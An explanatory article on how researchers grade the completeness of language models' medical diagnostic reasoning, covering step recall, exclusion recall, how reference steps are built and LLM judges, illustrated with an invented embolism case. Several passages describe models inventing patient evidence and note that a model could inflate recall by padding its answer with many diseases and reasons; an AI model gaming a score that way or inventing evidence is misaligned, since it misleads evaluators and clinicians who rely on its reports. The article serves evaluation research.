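# Measuring the completeness of a language model's diagnostic reasoning: recall of expected steps and exclusion of alternative diagnoses

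## What diagnostic reasoning contains and what a final answer leaves out

Diagnostic reasoning is the process of inferring, from a patient's symptoms, examination and test results, the disease that explains them. Large language models can do much of this reasoning in writing, but researchers have mostly graded them on the final answer. They check whether the disease the model names matches the reference diagnosis, which is the diagnosis accepted as correct for that case. Final-answer accuracy is the share of cases in which the two match.

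A model can score well on its final diagnosis while its text leaves out findings a clinician would rely on, or gives no reason for rejecting similar diseases. To measure completeness, researchers list the steps that good reasoning about the case should contain and count how many appear in the model's text. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, distinguish the "reasoning outcome", the conclusion a model reaches, from the "reasoning behaviour", the logic that leads to it. They found that most work on these models focuses on the outcome and disregards the behaviour.

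### One patient, four diseases

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath. Six days ago a surgeon replaced her left knee. The pain is on the right side and sharpens when she breathes in. Her left calf is swollen, her heart is beating fast and her blood oxygen is low. She has no fever. A chest X-ray shows clear lungs, an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) is normal apart from the fast beat, and two blood tests for heart muscle damage, taken some hours apart, are normal.

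Several diseases could explain these findings: a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot stuck in an artery of the lung), pneumonia, a heart attack, or an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). These four candidates form the differential diagnosis, or differential, which is the set of diseases that could plausibly explain a patient's findings at a given moment.

The diagnoses a clinician is considering depend on the moment, because the list changes as information comes in. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, describe diagnosis as a cycle in *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015). Clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis (a list or a single disease), and repeat these steps until they judge that they know enough. For each disease on the list, they ask what the history and examination should show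 if the patient had it, then check whether this patient's do.

The knee operation and the swollen calf are evidence for an embolism, since clots often form in the leg veins after such surgery and travel to the lung. Low oxygen with clear lungs also fits, because air is getting in but a blocked artery keeps blood from reaching it. The doctor orders a CT scan with contrast dye, timed to show both the lung arteries and the aorta. The scan shows a clot in the right lung and an intact aorta, so the doctor concludes that the patient has a pulmonary embolism.

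### Findings that count against a disease

Some findings, such as breathlessness, hardly help to choose between the four candidates because they can occur with all of them. A swollen calf is a discriminating finding, one much more likely under one candidate disease than another. It is common with an embolism and has no particular connection with pneumonia.

An absent finding can also help distinguish between diagnoses. Clinicians call it a pertinent negative when it counts against a disease, as the missing fever counts against pneumonia. How strongly it counts depends on the finding's sensitivity, which the National Academies define as the likelihood that the finding is present when the disease is. Few findings have a sensitivity of 100 percent, but the absence of one that does rules the disease out. The National Academies give the example that a patient without pain or stiffness does not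 have polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disorder.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 percent of patients with pneumonia have a fever and 10 percent of patients with an embolism do. A normal temperature is then 4.5 times as likely with an embolism (90 percent) as with pneumonia (20 percent). A doctor who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the odds at 4.5 to 1 in favor of an embolism. If these are the only two candidates, pneumonia still has a probability of about 18 percent, so ruling it out also depends on the clear X-ray.

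An exclusion rejects an alternative diagnosis and states the finding that counts against it, as in "Pneumonia is unlikely because she has no fever and her lungs are clear." "This is not pneumonia" is not an exclusion because it gives no finding. *Explanatory argumentation in natural language for correct and incorrect medical diagnoses* gives a template for generating exclusions automatically, which lists the symptoms that the rejected disease produces always or in 80 to 99 percent of cases and that are missing from the case description. But a symptom may be missing because nobody asked about it. The invented record has no information on whether the patient has a cough, so a model that rejected pneumonia "because she has no cough" would be making up its evidence.

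Aortic dissection was never the most likely explanation for this woman's pain, but it can kill within hours. That makes it a must-not-miss diagnosis, one so dangerous that a doctor has to consider it even when it is unlikely. The National Academies cite dissection and pulmonary embolism among the diseases for which the threshold for testing or treatment becomes quite low. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* advises doctors in high-risk situations to ask which diagnosis they must not miss and which finding contradicts their leading hypothesis. It also notes that nobody has yet shown that keeping an active differential reduces diagnostic error by itself.

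### Two correct answers

Now give the full record to two language models. Both answer "pulmonary embolism", and both get full marks for accuracy.

The first explanation includes the patient's recent knee surgery, pain that sharpens when she breathes in, low oxygen despite clear lungs, and a clot on the scan. The second covers the surgery, the low oxygen with clear lungs, and the clot, then rejects pneumonia, heart attack, and dissection, with a reason for each. It also includes a history of blood clots in the patient's mother, which is not in the record.

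Apart from whether the diagnosis is right, a grader can check whether the reasoning in these answers contains the expected steps and whether it explains why the alternative diagnoses fail. For both checks, the grader needs reference steps, which are single reasoning statements that the model's reasoning should contain, taken from a case report or written by an expert. Suppose an expert wrote eight reference steps for this patient.

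| Reference step | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent knee surgery raises the risk of a clot | yes | yes |
| The swollen calf suggests a clot in the leg | no | no |
| Pain that sharpens on breathing in fits an embolism | yes | no |
| Low oxygen with clear lungs fits a blocked artery | yes | yes |
| The scan shows a clot in the right lung | yes | yes |
| Against pneumonia: no fever, clear X-ray | no | yes |
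| Against heart attack: electrocardiogram and both blood tests show no heart damage | no | yes |
| Against dissection: the scan shows an intact aorta | no | yes |

Step recall is the share of reference steps found in the model's reasoning. The first answer contains four of the eight steps, so its recall is 50 percent. The second contains six, so its recall is 75 percent. Papers also call this measure completeness, reasoning recall or fact recall, and their formulas differ in detail. The calculation is the same as for a diagnostic test's sensitivity, with reference steps in place of sick patients.

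Precision is the share of the model's statements that are correct. All four statements in the first answer are correct, so its precision is 100 percent. The second answer has seven statements, one of them invented, so its precision is 86 percent. Omissions don't lower precision, so precision alone cannot be used to detect them. An answer consisting only of "the scan shows a clot in the right lung" would have perfect precision but a recall of one in eight.

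Overall recall has a limitation too, because it can rise without the answer ruling out any alternative diagnosis. The first answer gives four of the five steps that support the embolism, while the second gives three. If the first answer had also mentioned the calf, its overall recall would have risen to 63 percent, even though it discussed no other disease. Exclusion recall, a convenient label rather than a standard term, is step recall computed only over the steps that reject an alternative. The first answer gives none of these three steps, and the second gives all of them.

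### What the omission costs

From the first answer alone, a doctor cannot tell whether the model rejected dissection because of the scan, rejected it for a bad reason, or never took it into account. If the answer includes the rejection and the reason for it, the doctor can check on the scan whether the aorta is intact, and then agree or object.

The next decision may also depend on which diseases have been ruled out. Doctors treat an embolism with drugs that stop blood from clotting, and those drugs can make bleeding from a torn aorta much worse. If the scan had covered only the lung arteries, dissection might still be possible, and the doctor might want to check for it before giving the drug. The diseases doctors are considering also affect what they find out. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, a randomised experiment, cites earlier research in which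 general practitioners who generated several hypotheses early then asked their patients more questions. It also notes that doctors are less likely to detect a diagnosis they consider late or not at all, even when they receive information that supports it.

### Which text, and who grades it

The written rationale is the explanation in a language model's answer. Many recent models also generate a reasoning trace while working towards that answer, and the two texts may not agree. If the trace discusses dissection at length but the rationale omits it, the score depends on which text the grader reads.

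Evaluators often cannot grade a model's full reasoning because some companies show users only a summary of the trace. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on blood-cancer cases but graded the reasoning of only the 17 that gave full traces. This excluded the GPT-5 and Gemini series, which gave summaries.

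Even a full reasoning trace may not be a faithful account of the computation that produced the answer. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for a study that has no results yet, states that the study will grade the quality of the reasoning a model puts into words, not its faithfulness to the model's internal workings. Step recall also measures only the text, so it can show that a text gives no reason for rejecting dissection, but not what happened inside the model.

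Agha and colleagues plan to score 3,600 answers in the larger phase of their study. They estimate that each will take an expert 15 to 20 minutes, or 900 to 1,200 hours in total. To save this time, researchers can use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output against a reference or a rubric (a written scale for awarding points). For the invented patient, a judge would have to match "the aorta looks normal on CT" to the eighth reference step despite the different wording. It would also have to detect when nothing in the answer matches a step.

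### Medical schools had the problem first

Examiners were trying to grade medical students' reasoning as well as their answers decades before language models were tested on cases. *Assessing Clinical Reasoning* traces these efforts back to the patient management problems of the 1970s, in which candidates read a case and selected management decisions. Experts often disagreed about the right choices, and experienced clinicians did not always outscore their juniors. In script concordance tests, which came later, examinees judge whether a new symptom or result makes a diagnosis more or less likely, and examiners compare these judgements with those of experts.

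Williams and Klamen (2012), in *Examining the diagnostic justification abilities of fourth-year medical students*, studied this omission more directly by having 137 final-year students at Southern Illinois University write out, for nine cases, how they had used the patient's data to get from a differential to a final diagnosis. Two physicians graded each response. The justification scores and the usual examination scores mostly led to the same pass or fail result. When the results differed, the student would usually have passed on the examination score and failed on the justification score.

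How often a right answer is found to rest on poor reasoning depends heavily on whether the grader looks for errors or for gaps. Braun, Borrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Guessing right*, examined 1,135 correct diagnoses by German medical students and judged 92 percent of the explanations correct. Seven percent contained an error, and in the remaining 1 percent the student admitted to guessing. The study counted an explanation as "right reasoning" if it contained no wrong statement, so the 92 percent figure is closer to a measure of precision than of recall.

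In *Deliberate practice of diagnostic clinical reasoning reveals low performance*, Staal, Waechter and colleagues (2023) measured what students left out, using expert scorecards that listed the data to be marked as raising or lowering the probability of each diagnosis. The 121 first- and second-year students averaged 7.45 out of 10 for the final diagnosis and 3.9 for the justification. They marked data as raising a probability 7.7 times as often as lowering one, and this ratio was no different for incorrect diagnoses. The scoring method probably explains a good part of the contrast with Braun's result, but it cannot explain all of it, because these students were less advanced and worked on different cases.

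Qualified doctors also leave exclusions out of their written notes. Schaye, Miller and colleagues, in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, rated 252 hospital admission notes by doctors in training on a ten-point scale, the Revised-IDEA. The notes averaged 0.88 out of 2 for explaining the leading diagnosis and 0.49 out of 2 for explaining alternatives. Schaye and colleagues suspect that the trainees simply spent less time writing about the alternatives. Similarly, a model may have considered alternatives that its rationale doesn't mention.

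In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) later had physicians use the scale to score a language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which newer models have long since replaced. The model earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses, against 28 of 80 for senior physicians. However, a response can get full marks on the part of the scale that covers alternative diagnoses by giving two pieces of evidence about only one alternative. An answer about the invented patient could earn both points by citing the normal temperature and the clear X-ray as evidence against pneumonia, without mentioning the aorta.

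## Where the list of expected steps comes from

The eight reference steps for the woman with the blood clot came from an imaginary expert. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method, needs a list like that for each of hundreds or thousands of patients. Its developers can extract the steps from published case reports, ask physicians to write them, or split an existing explanation into single statements. The choice affects every score, because a model gets credit only for steps on the list.

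### Extracting steps from case reports

A case report is an article in which doctors describe one patient, often because the disease was rare or hard to recognise. In many reports, the doctors also discuss which other diseases they considered and why they rejected them. For *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 98,994 reports from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles, and used language models for most of the sorting.

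| Filter | Reports remaining |
|---|---|
| Free-access case reports, January 2005 to April 2025 | 98,994 |
| The text contains the word "differential" | 28,313 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini finds an adequate description of the patient, at least two plausible alternatives and a stated final diagnosis | 19,428 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finds no invented details or other faults in the converted case | 14,489 |
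| Test set: at least 4 out of 5 for explicit reasoning and for combining several findings | 897 |

The 897 test cases and the 13,092 training cases add up to 13,989, which is 500 short of the total.

During this process o4-mini also converted each report into a test case with three parts. The tested model reads only the case text, which should stop before anything gives the answer away. The other two parts are the final diagnosis and a numbered list of reasoning statements. Each statement is a short summary with a quotation from the article, and the quotation has to justify why a disease became more or less likely. In one example, the patient has abscesses in both Bartholin's glands, which lie beside the opening of the vagina. Her list has three steps:

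1. Lipomas and fibromas (benign lumps) are unlikely, because they are usually solid and rarely become infected.
2. Imaging rules out a cyst of the canal of Nuck, a passage in the groin.
3. Imaging shows fluid at the site of the glands, which supports an abscess.

Four physicians then reviewed 100 randomly selected cases, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. They found no invented details in 98 percent of the cases, judged the final diagnosis faithful to the article and reasonable to infer from the case text in 92 percent, and judged the reasoning steps faithful and clinically relevant in 93 percent. The review did not check whether o4-mini had overlooked any reasons given in the article, so it doesn't show how complete the reference lists are.

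Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, used the same archive to build a benchmark called MedR-Bench. They took only reports published after July 2024 so that the models they tested were unlikely to have been trained on them, though later models may well have been. From 3,817 reports they obtained 1,453 cases, of which 957 concern diagnosis and the rest treatment.

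MedR-Bench's reference steps are further from the original wording. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the reasoning in each report, drawing on the discussion section, and a second prompt told it to divide the summary into at most ten steps. The first prompt also describes the form the reasoning should take: a list of candidate diseases, a comparison of each with the findings, and a stepwise exclusion of the less likely ones. If a report's authors reasoned in a different order, the summary may not show it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion could have introduced errors. They had people check samples of the grader's decisions but describe no similar check of the reference lists.

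### Why the lists contain so many exclusions

MedCaseReasoning includes only case reports that contain the word "differential", which excluded 71 percent of them. The word is a crude test because doctors also use it for a count of the different white blood cells, but the next filter removed reports that didn't discuss at least two plausible alternative diagnoses. The extraction prompt then instructed o4-mini to include every alternative diagnosis in the article, with the reasons for considering and excluding it. The prompt has no similar instruction to include every finding that supports the final diagnosis.

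The three reference lists that Wu and colleagues print show this effect. Of their eight steps in total, seven reject an alternative diagnosis or distinguish it from the final one. The other step concerns the fluid at the Bartholin's glands.

One list is for a patient who developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body. The final diagnosis was schizophrenia. The reference steps rule out a recurrence of Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and drug use or another medical cause, but none of them gives positive evidence for schizophrenia.

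Three examples chosen for a paper can't establish the proportion of exclusion steps in all 14,489 lists. But the filters and the prompt both favor such steps, so overall step recall on this benchmark is probably close to exclusion recall. A model that argued well for its own diagnosis but discussed no alternatives could match at most one of those eight steps.

### Asking physicians to write the steps

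Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, object to references that a language model generated, including those in MedCaseReasoning and MedR-Bench, because they may contain false medical knowledge or flawed reasoning. The objection is only partly fair to MedCaseReasoning, whose medical content comes with quotations from doctors' own articles. But a language model chose and summarised those quotations, and physicians checked only 100 cases.

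Zhou and colleagues built their own benchmark, MedThink-Bench, by selecting 500 difficult questions from ten public datasets and having ten medical experts write the reasoning. Two physicians annotated each question independently, and a third settled any disagreement. Zhou and colleagues say the set is small because this annotation takes a lot of work. Disease diagnosis is only one of the benchmark's ten subjects, and the others include pharmacology and ethics.

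The preprint by Zhou and colleagues prints one list in full. A 62-year-old man has been in hospital for a week after a stroke when he develops a fever and a cough with pus, and an X-ray shows a new patch of infection in his lung. The question asks which of five microbes is the most likely cause. The experts' answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*, and they give three steps:

1. His temperature and white blood cell results suggest a bacterial infection.
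2. The timing of his symptoms and the X-ray suggest pneumonia acquired in hospital.
3. *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause of early pneumonia of this kind in patients who are not on a ventilator.

None of these steps rules out any of the other four microbes, so a model could get full marks for completeness here without mentioning them. But a model that left out the alternative diagnoses would score zero on the transplant patient's list. Physicians may well have written exclusions for other questions, but scores from the two benchmarks measure different things.

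Steps written by experts can also contain mistakes. The first step lists a white cell count of 8,900 per cubic millimetre as a sign of infection, but that is a normal count for an adult. A model that correctly ignored it might lose credit.

Still, a written list seems to be better than none. Zhou and colleagues also had an LLM judge determine how many steps each question needed. The twelve models they tested averaged between 0.82 and 0.91 this way, compared with 0.48 to 0.77 when the judge had the experts' list. Without the list, the judge apparently either required less or gave credit more easily.

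Radiologists' reasoning can also serve as a reference. Each case in the *EuroRadQA* benchmark includes several medical images, along with captions, a summary of the findings and a discussion of the differential diagnosis, all written by experts.

### How splitting changes the score

Before a paragraph of reasoning can serve as the list of expected steps, someone has to divide it into separate steps, whoever wrote it. How finely they divide it determines the number of expected steps, which is the denominator of the recall score.

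In one MedR-Bench case, a three-week-old girl is vomiting and listless, and her skin is growing darker. Her adrenal glands are enlarged, and a genetic test finds a mutation that prevents the glands from making hormones out of cholesterol. The diagnosis is congenital lipoid adrenal hyperplasia.

GPT-4o's summary rules out five other diseases in three sentences. The first covers 21-hydroxylase deficiency, a more common adrenal disorder in which 17-hydroxyprogesterone builds up, but the girl's level is low. The second covers two other enzyme deficiencies, and the third covers sepsis and meningitis.

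Suppose the list also has five supporting steps, including the final diagnosis, which MedR-Bench counts as a step. A hypothetical answer A includes all five supporting steps but rejects only one alternative, 21-hydroxylase deficiency. A hypothetical answer B includes only two supporting steps but rejects all five alternatives.

| Division of the exclusions | Steps on the list | Answer A | Answer B |
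|---|---|---|---|
| One step for all five diseases | 6 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| One step per sentence | 8 | 6 of 8 (75%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| One step per disease | 10 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

Answer A is ahead on the two shorter lists and behind on the longest, although neither answer has changed. Every step counts equally, so the exclusions carry more weight when they are listed separately than when they are merged. Answer A's score in the first row is also based on the assumption that the grader gives no credit for rejecting only one of the five diseases. A lenient grader might accept the merged step, which would raise Answer A's score to 100 percent.

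MedR-Bench's instructions allow any of these divisions. Each step should contain one conclusion, but GPT-4o should also put highly repetitive reasoning into a single step, and several rejections in a row could easily count as repetitive.

Each decision about the list matters more when the list is short. Wu and colleagues checked their grader on 33 cases with 89 reference steps, or about 2.7 per case. On a list of three steps, splitting one in two reduces each of the others from 33 to 25 percent of the case's score.

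In *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to extract the sentences that explain the diagnosis from 24 case reports in internal medicine. They instructed the model to add no reasoning of its own. In a separate stage, it divided these sentences into "atomic items", defined as clinically meaningful steps that support, exclude, differentiate, localise, characterise or explain the diagnosis.

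Wang and colleagues use these functions only to define what counts as an item, and they report no separate score for exclusions. If a benchmark stored the functions as labels, it would be easy to compute exclusion recall using only the items that exclude or differentiate.

They split the tested model's answer in the same way, and each item can match only one item in the other list. If the reference has separate items for sepsis and meningitis but one item in the model's answer covers both, one reference item stays unmatched. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each expert step with the model's whole explanation, so only the division of the reference still matters.

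Wang and colleagues checked their method by having GPT-4.1 turn the reference material into a dialogue in a physician's style, then scoring the dialogue against the same reference. Ideally, the two would have matched almost completely, but reasoning recall was only 0.77 and precision 0.67. They attribute much of the mismatch to extra explanatory wording and to differences in how the two texts were split. The dialogue may also have left out some of the reference content, since it was meant to be concise. Even so, a model with a recall of 0.77 may be doing as well as a text written directly from the reference.

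Splitting the reference into items can also turn trivial details into expected content. In one case, the reference described an electrocardiogram showing a blocked signal between the heart's chambers. The dialogue included the correct finding but lost credit because the reference items included the colors of the markers in the published figure.

### What the reports leave out

Case reports don't include every step of their authors' reasoning. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, so they measure recall but not precision. A model's score doesn't drop when the model adds a good reason that the report lacks.

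This protects the model from an unfair penalty, but it doesn't make the list complete. If the report on the woman with the blood clot never mentioned aortic dissection, a model that also left it out could still have a recall of 100 percent. A perfect score means the model covered the steps the authors chose to include, which may be fewer than a careful doctor would want.

Qiu and colleagues instead reply that reports may omit steps, but the steps they include count as essential evidence. The newborn's case is a problem for this view. According to its reference, initial investigations ruled out sepsis and meningitis early, but no result is given. The case summary given to the models contains no test for infection. A model could argue that neither disease explains the enlarged glands, but it could not reproduce the listed reason without inventing evidence.

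### Reasoning written after the answer

By the time doctors write a case report, they know the diagnosis, and they may have learned it from a test done late in the case. Wu and colleagues tried to exclude this hindsight by instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to flag any case whose reasoning relied on findings absent from the case text.

Wu and colleagues concede that some cases that passed the filter are impossible to solve without missing information. The paper's one complete example describes a 47-year-old woman with an abnormal mammogram, whose final diagnosis is sebaceous carcinoma, a cancer with features of the skin's oil glands. The case text ends when she chooses to have her breast removed. Both reference steps distinguish this cancer from others by how the cells look or stain under a microscope, but the biopsy in the case text reports none of those features. A model might state the differences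 from general knowledge, but it couldn't use them to decide what this patient has.

Wang and colleagues instead control the order of the evidence. The tested model first gets the history, examination and routine blood tests, then the images, and finally the results that could reveal the diagnosis. It writes its final reasoning after receiving those results. The reference reasoning still comes from an article whose authors knew the outcome.

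Hindsight may also affect which alternative diagnoses are listed. A doctor writing about the blood clot after a normal scan of the aorta might see no reason to mention dissection, although it was a must-not-miss diagnosis when the patient arrived. Experts who write steps for exam questions could make similar omissions when the questions come with answers, as MedThink-Bench's did.

The cases are also skewed toward unusual patients. Journals rarely publish ordinary cases of pneumonia, and 491 of MedR-Bench's 957 diagnostic cases involve a rare disease. Qiu and colleagues found that when models had all the test results, completeness on these cases was within about one percentage point of completeness overall. This is mildly reassuring, but the common diseases in the comparison also come from published reports, so the result doesn't show how well the models would explain their diagnoses of typical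 clinic patients.

### More than one good explanation

Two competent doctors can reject the same disease for different reasons. In the expert list for the woman with the blood clot, the electrocardiogram and blood tests rule out a heart attack. Another doctor might point out that her pain sharpens when she breathes in, which is unusual in a heart attack. This reason is weaker but legitimate, and a strict grader would give it no credit because it isn't on the list.

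Wu and colleagues respond that diagnostic reasoning is subjective, and they ask readers to treat reasoning recall as agreement with the patterns of many clinicians rather than as a "single gold standard". This defence is reasonable for an average over hundreds of cases by different authors, but for any one patient the list still records the reasoning of a single team.

Using several experts doesn't remove the problem if they must agree on one list. When the two physicians annotating a MedThink-Bench question disagreed, a third physician's version became the reference, even if the first two had both reasoned well. Zhou and colleagues checked how much the annotators agreed but scored the models only against the final version. Scoring the same answers against each physician's list separately would show how much a model's score depends on who wrote the steps.

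## Computing recall of the expected steps

Step recall takes little arithmetic once every patient in a benchmark has a list of reference steps. A judge, usually a language model, decides which steps appear in the tested model's text, and the evaluators average the fraction found across patients. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a match and which text the judge should read. Either choice can change a model's score by more than ten percentage points.

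### From yes-or-no judgements to a score

Qiu and colleagues call their measure completeness. For a patient whose reference list has M steps, the formula is

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i$$

where f is 1 if the judge, GPT-4o, finds step i in the model's reasoning and 0 if it doesn't. This is the calculation that gave the first answer about the woman with the blood clot its 50 percent.

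Wu and colleagues call their measure reasoning recall, and their formula includes the average over all N cases:

$$\text{Reasoning recall} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{|R_1 \cap T_1|}{|R_1|} + \dots + \frac{|R_N \cap T_N|}{|R_N|}\right)$$

Here R is the set of reasons in a case report, T is the set of reasons in the model's reasoning trace for that case, and the numerator of each fraction is the number of reasons they share. The report and the trace rarely use the same words, so this number comes from a language model, o4-mini, that identifies the shared reasons, rather than from an exact comparison of the two sets.

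Zhou and colleagues put the judge into the formula itself. For one question, the score is

$$R = \frac{|\{s \in S : \text{Judge}(s, r, q) = \text{Yes}\}|}{|S|}$$

where S is the set of expert steps, r is the model's whole rationale and q is the question. They then average over all 500 questions. They also had human experts grade the rationales, with a less fixed denominator: the experts decided during grading how many steps a question needed, then counted how many of those the rationale contained.

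Averaging by case gives a different result from pooling all the steps. Suppose a model finds four of the eight steps for the woman with the blood clot and all three for the patient with the abscesses. The average recall across the two cases is 75 percent, but the pooled recall is 7 of 11 steps, or 64 percent. Averaging by case gives each patient equal weight, so a step on a three-step list counts for more than a step on an eight-step list.

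### What the judge accepts as a match

Wu and colleagues tell the judge to look for statements in the trace that "state the equivalent justification for the diagnosis". In their prompt's example, the reference reason is that the patient has a fever. "The patient has a fever due to a viral infection" is a match, and a statement about a sore throat is not. The matching statement adds a cause that the reference doesn't mention, and it would presumably still match if that cause were wrong.

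*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced ClinMM-Bench, a newer benchmark that uses smaller units and stricter rules. It consists of 1,089 published case reports with 3,760 medical images. The tested model receives the text and images of each case over an average of 5.45 turns and revises its diagnosis as it goes. For scoring, a language model breaks both the reference reasoning and the tested model's reasoning into "atomic facts", each expressing a single relationship, such as a test being positive. Fact recall is the share of the reference facts that the tested model's facts match.

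The judge must not match a finding in blood to the same finding in spinal fluid, a finding on the left side to one on the right, or a confirmed finding to one that is only suspected or ruled out. However, one model fact can match several reference facts. A statement rejecting both sepsis and meningitis could count as a match for two reference facts, whereas the one-to-one matching of Wang and colleagues would leave one of them unmatched.

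When the reference facts are this small, a model can earn credit by repeating a laboratory result it has just received, because that result can be a reference fact on its own. Splitting can also separate a reason from its conclusion. If "the lungs are clear" and "pneumonia is unlikely" are two reference facts, a model could match both without connecting them.

### What extra and wrong statements cost

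Wu and colleagues leave out precision to avoid penalising good reasons that the case report lacks, but this means they don't penalise wrong statements either. A model could raise its recall by naming as many diseases as possible and giving several reasons against each. Zhou and colleagues also count only the expert steps found, so the same strategy could work on MedThink-Bench.

ClinMM-Bench's results suggest how harsh it would be to compute precision against the reference. Yang and colleagues report two measures based on the model's own facts:

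- Fact density is the share of them that are valid.
- Hallucination is the share that the reference doesn't support, according to the paper's methods section. The judge's prompt is more lenient and counts an unmatched fact as a hallucination only if it is incorrect or contradicts the reference.

The published scores are more consistent with the prompt than with the methods section. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a fact density of 0.412 and a hallucination score of 0.085. Assuming a valid fact is one that matches the reference, the scores would add up to 1 if every other fact were a hallucination. They add up to about 0.5, so roughly half of the model's facts were missing from the reference but not clearly wrong. Ordinary precision would have counted these as errors.

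Some of them may have been useful reasons missing from the report, and others may have been padding. Fact density can't distinguish between the two, and it can be high when recall is low. Meta's LLaMA-4-Scout had the highest density of the 15 models, 0.431, but its average recall across the eight specialties, weighted by number of cases, was only about 0.42. OpenAI's GPT-5, set to medium reasoning effort (GPT-5-medium), had the highest recall, 0.599, with a density of about 0.34.

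Qiu and colleagues avoid comparing extra statements with the case report at all. GPT-4o first sorts the steps in the model's text into four groups: those that only restate the patient's record, those that repeat an earlier conclusion, those that are irrelevant, and those that add something towards the diagnosis. Only the last group counts as effective reasoning. For each effective step, GPT-4o then generates search terms, summarises the top three web pages, and decides whether the step agrees with them. This gives two more measures:

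$$\text{Efficiency} = \frac{\text{effective steps}}{\text{all steps in the model's text}} \qquad \text{Factuality} = \frac{\text{correct effective steps}}{\text{effective steps}}$$

Suppose a model writes ten steps about the woman with the blood clot. Two restate her record, one repeats a conclusion, and the other seven are effective. Six of those seven are correct. Efficiency is 7/10, or 70 percent, and factuality is 6/7, or 86 percent. Neither number determines completeness, which is the share of the expert's eight steps that the judge finds in the model's text. The judge searches the whole text, so a sentence that lowers efficiency could still raise completeness.

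Factuality comes closest of these measures to checking the reasoning itself. According to the formula, however, the judge checks whether a step is correct using only the search results, without the patient's record. The second answer about the woman with the blood clot invented a history of clots in her mother. This statement might pass because a family history does raise the risk of clots, so web pages would support it.

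*M3CoTBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does compute precision against the reference. The benchmark has 1,079 questions about medical images, and its reference steps follow a fixed order: the type of image, its important features, the conclusion, and any further analysis. This predictable structure makes it more reasonable to treat an unlisted step as a fault. When a question has several reference paths, the score uses the one that overlaps most with the model's reasoning. This partly solves the problem of two doctors explaining the same diagnosis differently, if the annotators wrote down both explanations.

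Models with similar precision can omit very different shares of the expected steps. GPT-5 had a precision of 64 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 62 percent, but GPT-5's recall was 48 percent, compared with 70 percent for Gemini. Jiang and colleagues explain that GPT-5 often gave its answer directly, even though the prompt asked for all the intermediate steps. Its low recall may therefore be due more to steps it didn't write down than to steps it couldn't work out.

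### The transplant patient

The case of the patient who developed psychosis after a liver transplant shows what a perfect recall score can miss. Wu and colleagues compare two traces for this case, one from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and one from the same model after further training on MedCaseReasoning's reasoning lists.

| Reason in the case report | Trace before training | Trace after training |
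|---|---|---|
| Wilson disease has not returned: there is no copper build-up and copper metabolism is normal | Gives both findings | Gives the absence of copper deposits on the brain scan |
| Tacrolimus is not the cause: its level had not risen before the psychosis began, and the psychosis continued after the level fell | Missing | Rejects tacrolimus because its level was low |
| Drug use or another medical condition is not the cause: the doctors found no evidence of either | Missing | Considers and rejects these causes |
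| **Reasons recalled** | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Final diagnosis** | Post-liver-transplant psychosis (wrong) | Schizophrenia (correct) |

Both the recall and the diagnosis improved, but the second trace starts with an exclusion that isn't in the case report. It rules out liver rejection caused by not taking tacrolimus and mycophenolate, two drugs that prevent rejection of the new liver, because the tacrolimus level was low.

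That inference is backwards. Missed doses of tacrolimus are an obvious cause of a low level, so the finding supports the explanation that the trace rules out. A low level also makes rejection more likely, since there is less of the drug to prevent it. Other findings, such as normal liver tests, might have made rejection less likely, but the trace as printed includes none.

The mistake doesn't affect recall because ruling out the liver isn't one of the three reference reasons. The judge only checks whether the trace contains those reasons, and the trace contains all three.

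One of the three matches is loose. A low tacrolimus level is a fair argument against a side effect of the drug, but the doctors' argument was about timing, and the trace includes neither of their two observations. If the list had given the conclusion and the two observations as separate steps, the trace would have matched only one of those three steps. The score of 3 out of 3 means that the trace rejects the same three explanations as the doctors, not that its reasons are the same or sound.

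Adding precision against the reference would not solve this. It would penalise the faulty step about the liver, but it would equally penalise the trace's rejection of delirium, which could be sensible even though it isn't on the list. A check of each step against medical knowledge, like the one in MedR-Bench, would be more likely to find the error.

A judge can also give credit for an idea that the model abandoned. Zhou and colleagues describe a rationale in which Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, tried out a line of reasoning and later rejected it. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted the tentative reasoning as correct and scored the rationale higher than the human experts did.

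### Which attempt the judge reads

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators have to decide which answer to score. Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times on every case. If any diagnosis was correct, they randomly selected one of the correct attempts and scored its trace. Otherwise, they used an incorrect attempt.

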